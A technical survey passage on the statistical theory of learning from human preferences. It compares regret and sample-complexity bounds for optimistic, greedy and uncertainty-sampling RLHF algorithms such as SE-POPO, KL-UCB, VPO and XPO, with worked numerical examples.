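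A small construction shows where the dependence on d comes from. Each response has d features, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, in any combination. Every reward weight is either u or −u, and the learner has to find the signs. Changing one weight's sign changes a response's reward by only about u/√d, so finding that sign takes on the order of d/u² comparisons. If u is about √(d/n), the signs are still uncertain after n comparisons. Getting a constant fraction of them wrong lowers the reward by about u√d, or d/√n. Reducing this loss to ε takes on the order of d²/ε² comparisons.

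For a fixed number K of responses per prompt, *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves a smaller lower bound, of order √(dT) once T is at least d², because an algorithm with lower regret would also violate the lower bound that Chu and colleagues proved for ordinary linear bandits in 2011. The smaller rate appears, for example, with d unrelated prompts that have two responses each. Splitting n comparisons evenly among the prompts leaves an error of about √(d/n) in each reward difference, so about d/ε² comparisons suffice for an error of ε.

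Algorithms for finite sets of K responses have regret of order √(dT log K), up to other logarithmic factors. This bound is less helpful for language models because log K grows with response length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log K grows by 10.4 per token and exceeds a feature dimension of 4,096 once responses are longer than about 395 tokens. A learner that considers only a few sampled candidates per prompt has a small K, but its regret is then measured only against the best of those candidates.

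If the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to a uniform reference, the loss in the construction with d signs is about η/2 times the variance of the reward error. With an error of √(d/n) in each weight, this variance is d/n, so on the order of ηd/ε comparisons suffice. The lower bound in *Sharp Analysis* for d unrelated prompts is of the same order. The general upper bound is therefore larger than the lower bound by a factor of d.

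For K responses with unrelated rewards, the upper and lower bounds in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* match up to logarithmic factors, with no extra factor of K. The logarithmic lower bound applies when η ≤ √(T/K), and a lower bound of order √(KT) applies when η ≥ √(T log²K/K). With K = 10 responses and T = 1,000,000 rounds, these thresholds are about 320 and 730. These results don't settle whether an optimistic learner can reach ηd/ε for linear rewards in general.

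### Why a large reward range is expensive

The √T in the unregularised bounds comes from noise in the labels. If the better response always won the comparison, the algorithm in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds* would have regret of order d, up to logarithmic factors. A larger reward range makes the labels more predictable and bad responses easy to identify, but it can also make good responses hard to rank.

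Suppose a prompt has a wrong answer with reward 0, a correct answer with reward 9, and a correct and clearly explained answer with reward 10. The two correct answers beat the wrong one 99.988 and 99.995 per cent of the time. By the large-sample approximation, telling the correct answers apart by these win rates takes about 116,000 comparisons of each with the wrong answer. If people compare the two correct answers directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, and about 20 comparisons are enough.

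The factor 1/γ comes from treating every comparison as no more informative than the most lopsided one. It rises from 5 at B = 1 to 150 at B = 5 and 22,000 at B = 10. Dividing the rewards by ten wouldn't reduce this factor, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their units, so a reward difference of 10 always means odds of 22,000 to one.

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the problem is worse for tasks with many steps. If every step earns a reward, the range of a trajectory's total reward grows in proportion to its length, and 1/γ grows exponentially with that length. The paper proposes asking people to compare two actions at a single step, assuming the best policy takes over afterwards. The relevant range is then that of the actions' advantages, which can be much smaller, but annotators have to know what the best policy would achieve.

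### SE-POPO: updating the opponent

Chen and colleagues attribute the bounds' exponential growth with reward range to the choice of opponent. Many algorithms draw the second response from the reference policy, so as the main policy improves, it wins almost every comparison even when it is far from optimal. SE-POPO replaces the opponent in stages.

Within a stage, the opponent π_sam stays fixed and the learner runs an inner algorithm called POPO. It compares responses from its current policy with responses from π_sam, then chooses the reward r that maximises

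log-likelihood of r + α × (the win rate against π_sam that r predicts for its own Gibbs policy).

This approach applies optimism to win rates instead of rewards. People's choices reveal win rates directly, so the error in estimating them contains no factor of 1/γ. After T rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy's win rate against π_sam is of order √(dT log N), plus a term for the KL penalty.

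The remaining step converts win rates into rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, then its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The condition fails when the opponent is weak, but then POPO's policy must beat the opponent by a wide margin and can take its place as the new opponent.

For example, if each policy is a single response, the starting opponent's reward might be 10 below the best. If POPO comes within 0.1 of the best possible win rate, it wins at least 90 per cent of comparisons, so its reward is about 2.2 higher than the opponent's. Repeating this with each result as the next opponent reduces the shortfall from 10 to 7.8, 5.6, 3.5, 1.6 and 0.6. The algorithm runs about R such stages.

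Their main theorem says that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of

dR⁷ log N/ε²

samples, up to logarithms. It assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features of the prompt and both responses, though an appendix extends the result to a more general measure of complexity. The gap is in reward without the KL penalty, and η must grow faster than √T, so the faster 1/ε rate is not available.

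Chen and colleagues describe this as the first sample-size bound for RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model that is polynomial in the reward range. The next table compares its growth with that of the exponential factors, taking B = R and again ignoring constants.

| | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/γ | 5 | 150 | 22,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1/γ² | 26 | 23,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ |
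| R⁷ | 1 | 78,000 | 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁹ |

R⁷ is smaller than 1/γ² at R = 10, but smaller than 1/γ only when R exceeds about 21. At that range, the worst response would beat the best about once in a billion comparisons. The theorem shows that the bound need not grow exponentially with R, but for moderate ranges its bound is no better than the one from the likelihood-ratio ellipsoid. A tighter analysis might reduce the seventh power.

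Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human annotators. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and XPO, which adds a reward-based bonus to DPO. The last two rows of the table are from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge to compare answers.

| After three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
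|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out training prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Average answer length, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO led in every quality comparison, but its lead over XPO was less than a percentage point under the reward model used in training. On nine academic benchmarks, it came first in four, DPO in three and XPO in two. The implementation simplifies the bonus because generating new responses during training was too slow. The simplified bonus only lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, and Chen and colleagues think this encourages longer answers.

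These comparisons don't vary the reward range. A separate test of the opponent is closer to the theory. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy, then with one of them from the initial model. The win rate over the initial model after three rounds was 91.2 per cent with the current policy as opponent and 89.4 per cent with the initial model. The average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds with the current policy as opponent, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the initial model. (The published table has the two third-round rewards the other way round, which contradicts both the paper's discussion and its main results.)

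### Can the factor 1/γ disappear?

Research on logistic bandits suggests that the increase in the bound from a large reward range need not grow with the number of rounds. In most rounds, a good learner compares two near-optimal responses. Their rewards are nearly equal, so the slope of the logistic function at their difference is close to its maximum of 1/4. An analysis that uses the slope at each comparison made, instead of the smallest possible slope, should need the factor 1/γ only for the early rounds.

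Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, develop this kind of analysis for general reward classes. They define a locally sensitive eluder dimension, which accounts for the changing slope, and prove a regret bound without the unfavourable dependence on 1/γ. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward.

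Like SE-POPO's guarantee, this result shows that learning from comparisons does not inherently require the exponential factor. Neither result removes the factor for an algorithm that always compares its policy with a weak reference model, because one side keeps winning nearly all of those comparisons throughout training. Whether 1/γ can also be removed from the 1/ε rate under a KL penalty is a separate question.

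### A reward outside the assumed class

The bounds so far assume that the class of rewards contains the true one. Suppose that people like tables in answers to data requests and dislike them in other answers, but the reward model gives tables the same weight for every prompt. A table raises the true reward by 0.2 for data requests and lowers it by 0.2 for other prompts, so the answer with a table wins 55 per cent of comparisons in the first case and 45 per cent in the second. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the estimated weight converges to zero. At η = 10 with a uniform reference policy, the learner's suboptimality gap is then 0.043, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

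Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound this loss for numerical rewards between 0 and 1. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the reward in the class that comes closest to the true one. Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to every bonus, so that the sum stays above the true reward, and the result capped at 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order

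η [d_R log(N_R T/δ) + Tζ²].

Dividing by T gives the average gap. The part from limited data shrinks roughly like 1/T, but an error of order ηζ² remains however many ratings the learner collects. The error ζ is squared for the same reason as in the fast rate. In the example, ζ = 0.1 and ηζ² = 0.1, about twice the actual loss. Ignoring constants, reaching ε = 0.01 at η = 10 requires ζ ≤ √(ε/η) ≈ 0.032.

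The definition of ζ is strict, because one badly modelled response to one prompt can determine its value. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several guesses for ζ and selecting among them, as in earlier work on misspecified models. For tasks with H steps and rewards up to 1 at each step, the permanent error is of order ηH³ζ². Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback and heavy-tailed errors to future work.

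A developer can reduce ζ by adding features, but this increases d. Suppose η = 10 and there are a million ratings, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and ζ = 0.05, the bound on the average gap is 0.001 + 0.025 = 0.026. With a hundred features that represent the reward perfectly, it is 0.1, so the smaller model has the better guarantee despite its slight error. The larger model's bound is lower only after about four million ratings.

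## Is explicit optimism needed?

An optimistic learner has to measure its uncertainty about responses that nobody has judged yet, which greedy sampling does not require. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps the greedy policy random enough for logarithmic regret, but the proven regret bounds include a factor that grows exponentially with η.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

In each round, the online algorithm of Wu and colleagues compares a response from its current Gibbs policy with one from the reference policy, then refits the reward to all the comparisons so far. For a finite class of N rewards that contains the true one, their theorem bounds the regret by order e^η d_E log(NT/δ), where d_E is the eluder dimension for reward differences. The proof in the appendix gives ηe^(2η) instead of e^η. The proof first bounds the gap by η times a mean squared error under an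 intermediate Gibbs policy. The proof for KL-UCB used optimism to replace that policy with the current one without loosening the bound. The proof for greedy sampling has to use the likelihood-ratio bound between Gibbs policies, which adds the factor e^(2η).

The offline version fits the reward once and outputs its Gibbs policy. It needs on the order of

ηe^(2η) C log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C is the largest ratio between a pair's probability under the reference policy and its probability in the data. Raising η from 1 to 10 multiplies this number by about 660 million. (The published constants are too small, because one step uses the slope of the logistic function where it needs the slope squared, but this doesn't affect the order.)

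Wu and colleagues describe their assumption as single-policy coverage, as in the pessimistic results, but it requires the data to cover the reference policy rather than the best one. Every Gibbs policy is within a factor of e^η of the reference, so data that covers the reference covers them all. Pessimism therefore keeps an advantage on curated datasets that leave out bad responses. If the pairs come from the reference policy, C is 1 and greedy sampling needs no further coverage assumption.

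Wu and colleagues also ran simulations, all in the online setting. Prompts and six fixed responses were random five-dimensional vectors, and the reward for prompt x and response a was xᵀWa, where W was an unknown 5 × 5 matrix. At η = 1, they compared greedy sampling with optimistic versions that added a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times each response's uncertainty. Over five runs, the regret curves had similar shapes, with slightly higher regret for greedy sampling. They compared greedy sampling with pessimism only in theory, where both reach the 1/ε rate.

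The optimistic learners in this test used only small bonuses. With 25 unknown weights and reward differences of up to 1, the proved confidence radius is above 25, at least 50 times the multipliers they used. The simulation suggests that a small bonus helps a little, but it did not test a bonus as large as the theory requires.

### A regret bound without the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension from the bound. Their proof has three steps and is easiest to follow for numerical ratings, where the learner draws one response per round from its greedy policy πₜ and fits the reward r̂ₜ by least squares.

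1. **From the gap to a squared error.** By the gap identity, the gap in round t is at most ηSₜ. Here Sₜ is the mean squared error of r̂ₜ under the Gibbs policy for some reward between r\* and r̂ₜ.

2. **From the squared error to past data.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward satisfies the following in every round:

   ∑ E_πᵢ[(r̂ₜ − r\*)²] ≤ 72 log(2NT³/δ), summed over the earlier rounds i < t.

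   Any two Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), so Sₜ is at most e^(2η) times the error under each of the t − 1 earlier policies. Averaging over those policies gives

   Sₜ ≤ 72e^(2η) log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

3. **Summing over rounds.** The sum of 1/(t − 1) from t = 2 to T is at most 1 + log T, and S₁ is at most 1. Therefore

   Regret ≤ η + 72ηe^(2η)(1 + log T) log(2NT³/δ) = O(ηe^(2η) log T log(NT/δ)).

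This proof doesn't need the eluder dimension, because every earlier policy already gave some probability to each response that matters now.

The lock with 10,000 combinations shows how this is possible despite a large eluder dimension. Suppose the problem has a KL penalty, a uniform reference policy and a reward of 1 for the right combination. At η = 1, even the best policy rarely tries that combination, so a learner that always keeps the reference policy loses only 0.00007 per round. At η = 10, it loses 0.12 per round, and the factor e^(2η) in the bound has grown to 490 million.

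### Comparisons need only one factor of e^η

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for Bradley–Terry comparisons, using the algorithm of Wu and colleagues. A small change to the second step improves it. Let Δ = r̂ₜ − r\* be the reward error, and suppose a¹ comes from any earlier policy and a² from the reference policy. Then

E[(Δ(a¹) − Δ(a²))²] ≥ Var_ref(Δ),

because no number is closer to Δ(a²) in mean square than its average. The gap is at most η/2 times the largest variance of Δ under the Gibbs policies between π\* and πₜ, and each of those variances is at most e^η Var_ref(Δ). The regret is therefore of order

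ηe^η log T log(NT/δ)/γ.

This argument uses only the information from the second response. The same bound would hold if the learner drew both responses in every comparison from the reference policy and used its greedy policy only to answer users. Wang and colleagues attribute their results to the implicit exploration of greedy sampling. For comparisons, the bound does not require the greedy policy to explore, because under a strong penalty the reference policy already produces the responses that matter.

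The factor e^η also has an upper limit of 1/p if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least p, because no policy can then raise a response's probability by more than a factor of 1/p. With three responses and a uniform reference policy, the limit is 3, however weak the penalty. This limit doesn't help for language models, because most responses have extremely small probabilities.

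### Comparing the upper bounds

For numerical ratings, KL-UCB has regret of order ηd_R log(NT/δ), where d_R is the eluder dimension for single responses. Greedy sampling replaces d_R with e^(2η) log T, so its bound is smaller when

e^(2η) log T < d_R.

The table gives the largest η that satisfies this condition for T = 100,000. The last column uses the improved factor e^η for comparisons, with the eluder dimension for reward differences.

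| Eluder dimension | Largest η, ratings | Largest η, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

At η = 10 (a penalty weight of 0.1), greedy sampling has the smaller bound only if the eluder dimension exceeds about 5.6 billion for ratings or 250,000 for comparisons. Neural networks may have eluder dimensions that large, but KL-UCB's bound would then also be too large to be useful.

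For linear rewards, log N and the eluder dimension are both about d, up to logarithmic factors. Greedy sampling then needs about ηe^(2η)d/ε ratings, and KL-UCB needs about ηd²/ε. When η is small, greedy sampling therefore matches the lower bound's linear dependence on d, which no one has yet proved for optimism.

The comparison also depends on constants. The next table shows how many rounds each proof needs to guarantee an average gap of 0.01, with a million candidate rewards, an eluder dimension of 100 and δ = 0.05. Both columns use the factor η/2 from the gap identity.

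| η | Greedy sampling | KL-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 1 | 34 million | 17 million |
| 2 | 660 million | 36 million |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 190 million |

None of this proves that one algorithm is better than the other, because a larger upper bound may only reflect a looser proof. Showing that optimism is necessary at large η would require problems on which greedy sampling has high regret and an optimistic learner does not. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

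With ratings, a greedy learner's regret does seem to grow exponentially with η in some cases. In the earlier example, where the learner estimates C's reward as 0 although C is the best response, a greedy learner tries C about once in 150 rounds at η = 10 and once in 22,000 rounds at η = 20. It loses about 0.5 in each round, so it accumulates regret of about 70 for every rating of C at η = 10 and about 11,000 at η = 20.

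The exponential factor matters mainly at the start of training. Once the learner's reward estimates are within 1/η of the truth on every response, its policies give each response a probability within a constant factor of the optimal one. The published bound multiplies the exponential factor by log T, as if the early mistakes continued throughout training. A proof that accounted for the improving estimates might show that greedy sampling does much better over long runs.

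### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a small problem with numerical ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η. At large η, it could stay concentrated on a poor response, and KL-UCB did better.

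The direction agrees with the theory, but the crossover probably came at a larger η than the bounds suggest. With nine prompt-response pairs, a ridge of 1 and 5,000 rounds, the eluder dimension is at most about 60, so KL-UCB has the smaller bound once η exceeds about 1. Moderate values of η in a range that reaches 2,000 are presumably larger than 1.

This experiment appears to contradict the simulation by Wu and colleagues, where optimism did slightly better at η = 1, but the size of the bonus could explain the difference. The bonus in the KL-UCB theorem multiplies the uncertainty by √(16 log(2NT/δ)), which is about 15 for this problem at δ = 0.05. If the experiment used that multiplier, KL-UCB would have kept exploring long after the best response was clear from the ratings. Tuning the bonus across the full range of η would be a fairer test of optimism, but neither experiment did this.

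The result at large η may not hold for comparisons. With ratings, the greedy learner gets stuck because it gets feedback only on the responses it chooses. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the second response always comes from the reference policy. With three responses and a uniform reference policy, each would be the second response a third of the time even at η = 2,000, and a wrong estimate would soon change. The learner could still get stuck if the reference policy rarely produces the good response.

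### Preferences without an underlying reward

Both papers also cover general preferences, where there is no reward to maximise, by defining the objective as a game between two policies. Each policy is scored on winning comparisons against the other, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The target is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that is a best response to itself. The learner's gap is how far the learned policy's value against its strongest opponent falls below the equilibrium value.

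The equilibrium policy still has the Gibbs form, with each response's reward replaced by its win rate against the policy itself. Likelihood ratios between policies therefore stay bounded, and greedy sampling works again. Greedy sampling here means fitting the win probabilities by maximum likelihood and using the equilibrium policy for that fit. Wu and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this setting, with the eluder dimension multiplied by a factor of ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η). Wang and colleagues reduced that factor to ηe^η, which at η = 1 lowers it from about 8,100 to 2.7. They also proved a bound of order ηe^(3η) log T log(NT/δ), which does not contain the eluder dimension.

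Explicit optimism is awkward here because the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A must add up to one, and adding a bonus to both breaks this rule. GP-UCB avoids the problem because it adds no bonus to its estimate.

A 2026 paper by Junghyun Lee, Minju Hong and others extends greedy sampling to other penalties. It assumes that win probabilities depend on a bilinear function of the two responses' features (linear in each response's features when the other's are fixed), that the penalty is strongly convex, and that the data cover the features well. According to Wang and colleagues, the regret is then polylogarithmic, growing as a power of log T, but the different assumptions prevent a direct comparison with their own bound. Feature coverage is a substantial assumption, because the usual purpose of a bonus is to collect data about neglected features.

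### When only the top response matters

The KL-regularised value J is highest when the learner gets every probability right. Many developers instead use a reward model to rank several responses and keep the top one. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures the loss from choosing the response with the highest fitted reward and calls this loss temperature-zero regret.

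Learning which response is best can be much faster than learning its exact reward. If the rewards of two responses differ by 0.5, the better one wins 62 per cent of comparisons. The probability that the worse one wins at least half of n comparisons is at most 0.97ⁿ, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at n = 1,000. The suboptimality gap in J at η = 1 shrinks only as 1/(2n), so it is still about 0.0005 at the same n. The learner has almost certainly ranked the two responses correctly by this point, but it is still adjusting how often to use each.

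Kang proves this pattern for a greedy learner that draws both responses from its current policy:

- Online, the total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant, however many rounds there are.
- With a fixed dataset of comparisons between reference-policy responses, the expected loss falls exponentially in n, so a loss of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

The constants in both bounds depend on the problem, and the online constant also depends on η. If rewards are at most B in absolute value after subtracting their average under the reference policy, the online bound grows like e^(8ηB). For B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at η = 1 and 5.5 × 10³⁴ at η = 10. The offline bound has no such factor, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer online sampling.

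The proof requires the class of rewards to be compact and to contain the true reward. It also requires a margin, meaning that under every reward in the class, and for almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed amount. A reward that picks a wrong response must then differ clearly from the true reward, and the chance that it fits the data better than the true reward falls exponentially.

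Under this margin condition, the theorem is informative only for reward classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidates. Suppose instead that the weights θ can be anywhere in a ball. Moving θ gradually changes the rewards gradually, so one response can overtake another only by first tying with it. The condition forbids ties for the top place, so every reward in the class would have the same best response and there would be nothing to learn.

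For linear rewards and a dataset with good coverage, a margin under the true reward alone would be enough. The confidence radius grows only like √log(1/δ), so the confidence set can become small enough to determine the ranking even as δ falls exponentially with n. For language models, even a margin under the true reward is doubtful, because they can produce many versions of an answer that people like about equally, but confusing two nearly equal answers loses little reward.

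Kang simulated the same kind of linear problem as Wu and colleagues but searched for a case with a clear best response, accepting the 47th candidate. In that case, the best response led by at least 0.27 on all 20,000 prompts and by 1.9 on average. At η = 1, 2 and 3, the loss from the top-ranked response was close to zero well before round 100. With up to 1,000 offline comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale). The box of matrices that Kang fitted includes the zero matrix, under which all responses tie, so the experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's margin condition. Greedy sampling still did well, which suggests that the condition is stronger than necessary.

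### Asking about whatever is most uncertain

A learner can also separate exploration from the choice of policy. It chooses the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain, whether or not either response looks good, and asks people to compare the pair. After n comparisons, it outputs the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood reward. Das and colleagues developed this approach and called it active preference optimisation.

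For linear rewards, a guarantee follows from results in earlier sections. The largest uncertainty over all pairs never increases, because comparisons only add information. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of its squares, so after n comparisons every pair satisfies

‖z‖²_Σₙ⁻¹ ≤ (2d/n) log(1 + n/d).

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the uncertainty is at most 0.12 for every possible pair, whereas an optimistic learner has this guarantee only on average over the pairs it draws. The error in any reward difference is at most βₙ times the uncertainty, and the variance of a quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range. The gap identity then gives

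J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/4) βₙ² (d/n) log(1 + n/d).

With the likelihood-ratio ellipsoid, reaching a suboptimality gap of ε takes on the order of ηd²/(γε) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same order as with optimism under the KL penalty. The guarantee doesn't require a bonus in the policy or coverage by the reference policy, and it has no factor exponential in η. So if the only goal is a good final model, optimism isn't necessary for the fast rate.

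| | Greedy sampling | Optimism | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the responses come from | Gibbs policy for the estimate, and the reference policy | Gibbs policy for the estimate plus a bonus, and a baseline policy | The most uncertain pair |
| Comparisons for a gap of ε, linear rewards | ηe^η d/(γε) | ηd²/(γε) | ηd²/(γε) |
| Needs an uncertainty estimate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of the responses while learning | Improves | Improves | May stay poor |

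Uncertainty sampling can waste comparisons on responses that are certainly bad. Suppose the data already show that adding a string of random characters lowers the reward by between 3 and 5. An optimistic learner would avoid such responses, because even the most favourable value, a loss of 3, is bad. An uncertainty sampler would keep requesting comparisons until the loss was estimated as precisely as everything else. With paid annotators this costs only money, but if the comparisons come from users, they may keep seeing terrible answers and the regret can grow in proportion to T.

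BT-UCB lies between the two approaches. Users who see only its first response get steadily better answers, while its second response supplies the information. In practice, BT-UCB and pure uncertainty sampling both have difficulty finding the most uncertain response, which the reference policy may almost never produce.

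## Can optimism be carried out with a language model?

When rewards are linear in fixed features, a matrix calculation gives the confidence set, meaning the rewards that remain plausible given the comparisons. This calculation has no exact equivalent for neural networks, so most practical methods replace the confidence set with an extra term in the training loss.

### Why the confidence set is impractical

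Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change with every update and the matrix Σₙ from earlier comparisons no longer describes them. If every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model counted as a feature, Σₙ would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Freezing the network and using only the 4,096 features from its last layer is feasible, since Σₙ then has only 17 million entries. But the confidence set then contains only rewards that are linear in the frozen features, and the true reward may not be one of them. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing alignment methods leave out optimism and pessimism largely because confidence intervals for neural networks are hard to construct.

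Even with an exact ellipsoid, a search for the best policy and reward can get stuck at one of the local maxima mentioned earlier. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference policy is uniform, η = 10, and the first response's reward minus the second's could be anywhere from −1 to 1.2. The best optimistic policy almost always gives the first response, with a possible improvement of 0.53 over the reference. Almost always giving the second response is also a local maximum, with a possible improvement of 0.43, and a search that starts from a policy favouring that response will stop there. With many features, there can be a huge number of local maxima. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that maximising this kind of uncertainty bonus is computationally intractable in multi-step problems, even with finitely many states and actions.

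### Adding the optimal value to the likelihood

Let J\*(r) be the highest KL-regularised value that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. An optimistic learner wants a reward with a high J\*(r) that still fits the data. Instead of enforcing a limit on the fit, it can minimise

Lₙ(r) − αJ\*(r),

where Lₙ is the negative log-likelihood and α > 0 sets the degree of optimism. Kumar and Becker used this idea in control theory in 1982.

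The minimiser, r̃, is still optimistic in the earlier sense. Any reward that fits the data at least as well as r̃ has an optimal value no higher than J\*(r̃), because otherwise its total would be lower than that of r̃. So r̃ is the most favourable reward in a likelihood-ratio set, and α determines the size of that set.

Preferences leave one constant per prompt undetermined, and here the constant matters. Adding ten to every reward leaves Lₙ unchanged and raises J\* by ten, so without a further condition the objective has no minimum. Mei and colleagues choose a calibration policy π_cal and consider only rewards whose average under it is zero. The calculation used earlier for the adversarial regulariser, with π_cal in place of π_ref, then gives

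J\*(r) = −(1/η) E_cal[log(π_r/π_ref)].

In the example where one response wins 70 of 100 comparisons, let η = 1 and let the reference policy be uniform and also serve as π_cal. For a reward difference of u between the two responses, J\* is then log cosh(u/2), which equals −½ log σ(u) − ½ log σ(−u) minus a constant. The bonus therefore has exactly the same effect as deleting α/2 wins and α/2 losses from the data. With α = 20, the learner fits 60 wins out of 80, and its estimated difference rises from 0.85 to 1.10. An α of about 30 raises it to 1.29, the upper end of the 95% likelihood interval. Once α reaches 60, no losses remain and the estimate grows without limit.

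A fixed α also loses its effect as data accumulate. After 10,000 comparisons with the same win rate, α = 30 moves the estimate by only 0.003, while the 95% interval extends 0.043 on each side. Moving it to the end of the interval would take an α of about 430. The weight on the bonus therefore has to grow roughly as √n.

### One extra term in the DPO loss

DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with (1/η) log(π/π_ref). This works because the normalising constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

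The same substitution turns the optimistic objective into a loss for the policy. If a⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ is the other, online VPO minimises

−∑ log σ((1/η) log[π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)] − (1/η) log[π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻)]) + (α/η) E_cal[log π(a | x)].

The sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The last term lowers the log-probability of responses that π_cal produces, and a developer can estimate this term from samples. The condition on the average reward is no longer needed, because every policy corresponds to some reward that satisfies it.

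This form of optimism applies to the policy's improvement over a baseline, so it doesn't raise the reward of every uncertain response. In the example with responses A, B and C, the estimated reward of A is 0.85 above B's, and C's could be anywhere from −2 to 2. With η = 10, π_cal = π_ref and a reference policy that gives C once in a thousand, J\* is 0.88 if C's reward is 2 and 0.36 if it is −2, so the learner tries C. If the reference policy instead gives each response a third of the time, J\* is 0.94 if C's reward is 2 and 1.12 if it is −2. The learner then assumes that C's reward is −2, because avoiding a common bad response would be a large improvement.

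In the second case, the optimistic bound still applies if people compare the learner's responses with the reference policy's, because a third of the comparisons then include C. If both responses come from the learner's policy, C may hardly ever appear.

### The guarantees of VPO and XPO

Online VPO does draw both responses from its current policy. For linear rewards with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, Mei and colleagues prove a regret of order

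e^((2 + η)B) √(κdT),

up to logarithms, where κ is the largest ratio π_cal/π_ref. At B = 1 and η = 10 the exponential factor is about 163,000. The proof treats the reward class as finite, and the published bound omits the logarithm of its size. For linear rewards that logarithm is about d, so including it and retuning α gives a regret of order d√T, as for ordinary optimism, but with the exponential factor still in place.

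Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, avoid the exponential dependence on η with an algorithm called XPO. In each round, the first response a comes from the current policy and the second response ã from the reference policy. The learner then minimises the DPO loss plus

α ∑ log π(ãᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the second responses so far. This is VPO's bonus with the reference policy as π_cal, apart from the scaling of α. Xie and colleagues warn that when the KL penalty is weak, drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

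Their guarantee uses a quantity called coverability. For a class Π of policies,

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max over x, a and π in Π of π(a | x)/μ(a | x).

Here μ is any distribution over responses, and the learner does not need to know the best one. The coverage coefficients in earlier sections used the reference policy in place of μ, so they can be much larger. For a single prompt, the minimum works out as

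C_cov = ∑ over responses of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives that response.

Suppose Π contains only the reference policy and a policy that always gives one response, which the reference policy gives with probability one in a million. Then C_cov is about 2, whereas the second policy's probability ratio to the reference policy is a million for that response. For the lock with 10,000 combinations and a policy for each one, C_cov is 10,000.

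If the class contains the best policy π\*, XPO finds a policy with a suboptimality gap of at most ε using

Õ(C_cov log|Π|/ε²)

comparisons. This expression omits a factor of (V + R)² e^(4R), where R is the reward range and ηV bounds |log(π/π_ref)| for every policy in the class. With V = R = 1 the factor is about 218. The rate is also the slower 1/ε², although Xie and colleagues expect that a tighter bound is possible under a strong KL penalty. Setting α according to the theorem requires C_cov, which a developer could not calculate for a language model.

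Xie and colleagues also prove that online DPO without a bonus can need exponentially many samples. For any η above 11.5, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½e^(η/8) rounds has a gap of at least 1/8. At η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds.

The cause is a reference policy that rarely gives the better response, and this affects greedy sampling too. In the one-in-a-million example at η = 20, suppose there are only these two responses and a greedy learner keeps the reference policy while the data are uninformative. It draws two responses per round, so it needs about 500,000 rounds on average to draw the rare one, and it loses 0.31 in each. Some exponential dependence on η is therefore unavoidable for this greedy learner in the worst case. XPO's bonus lowers the probability of the common response every time it appears, so the learner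 tries the rare one much sooner.

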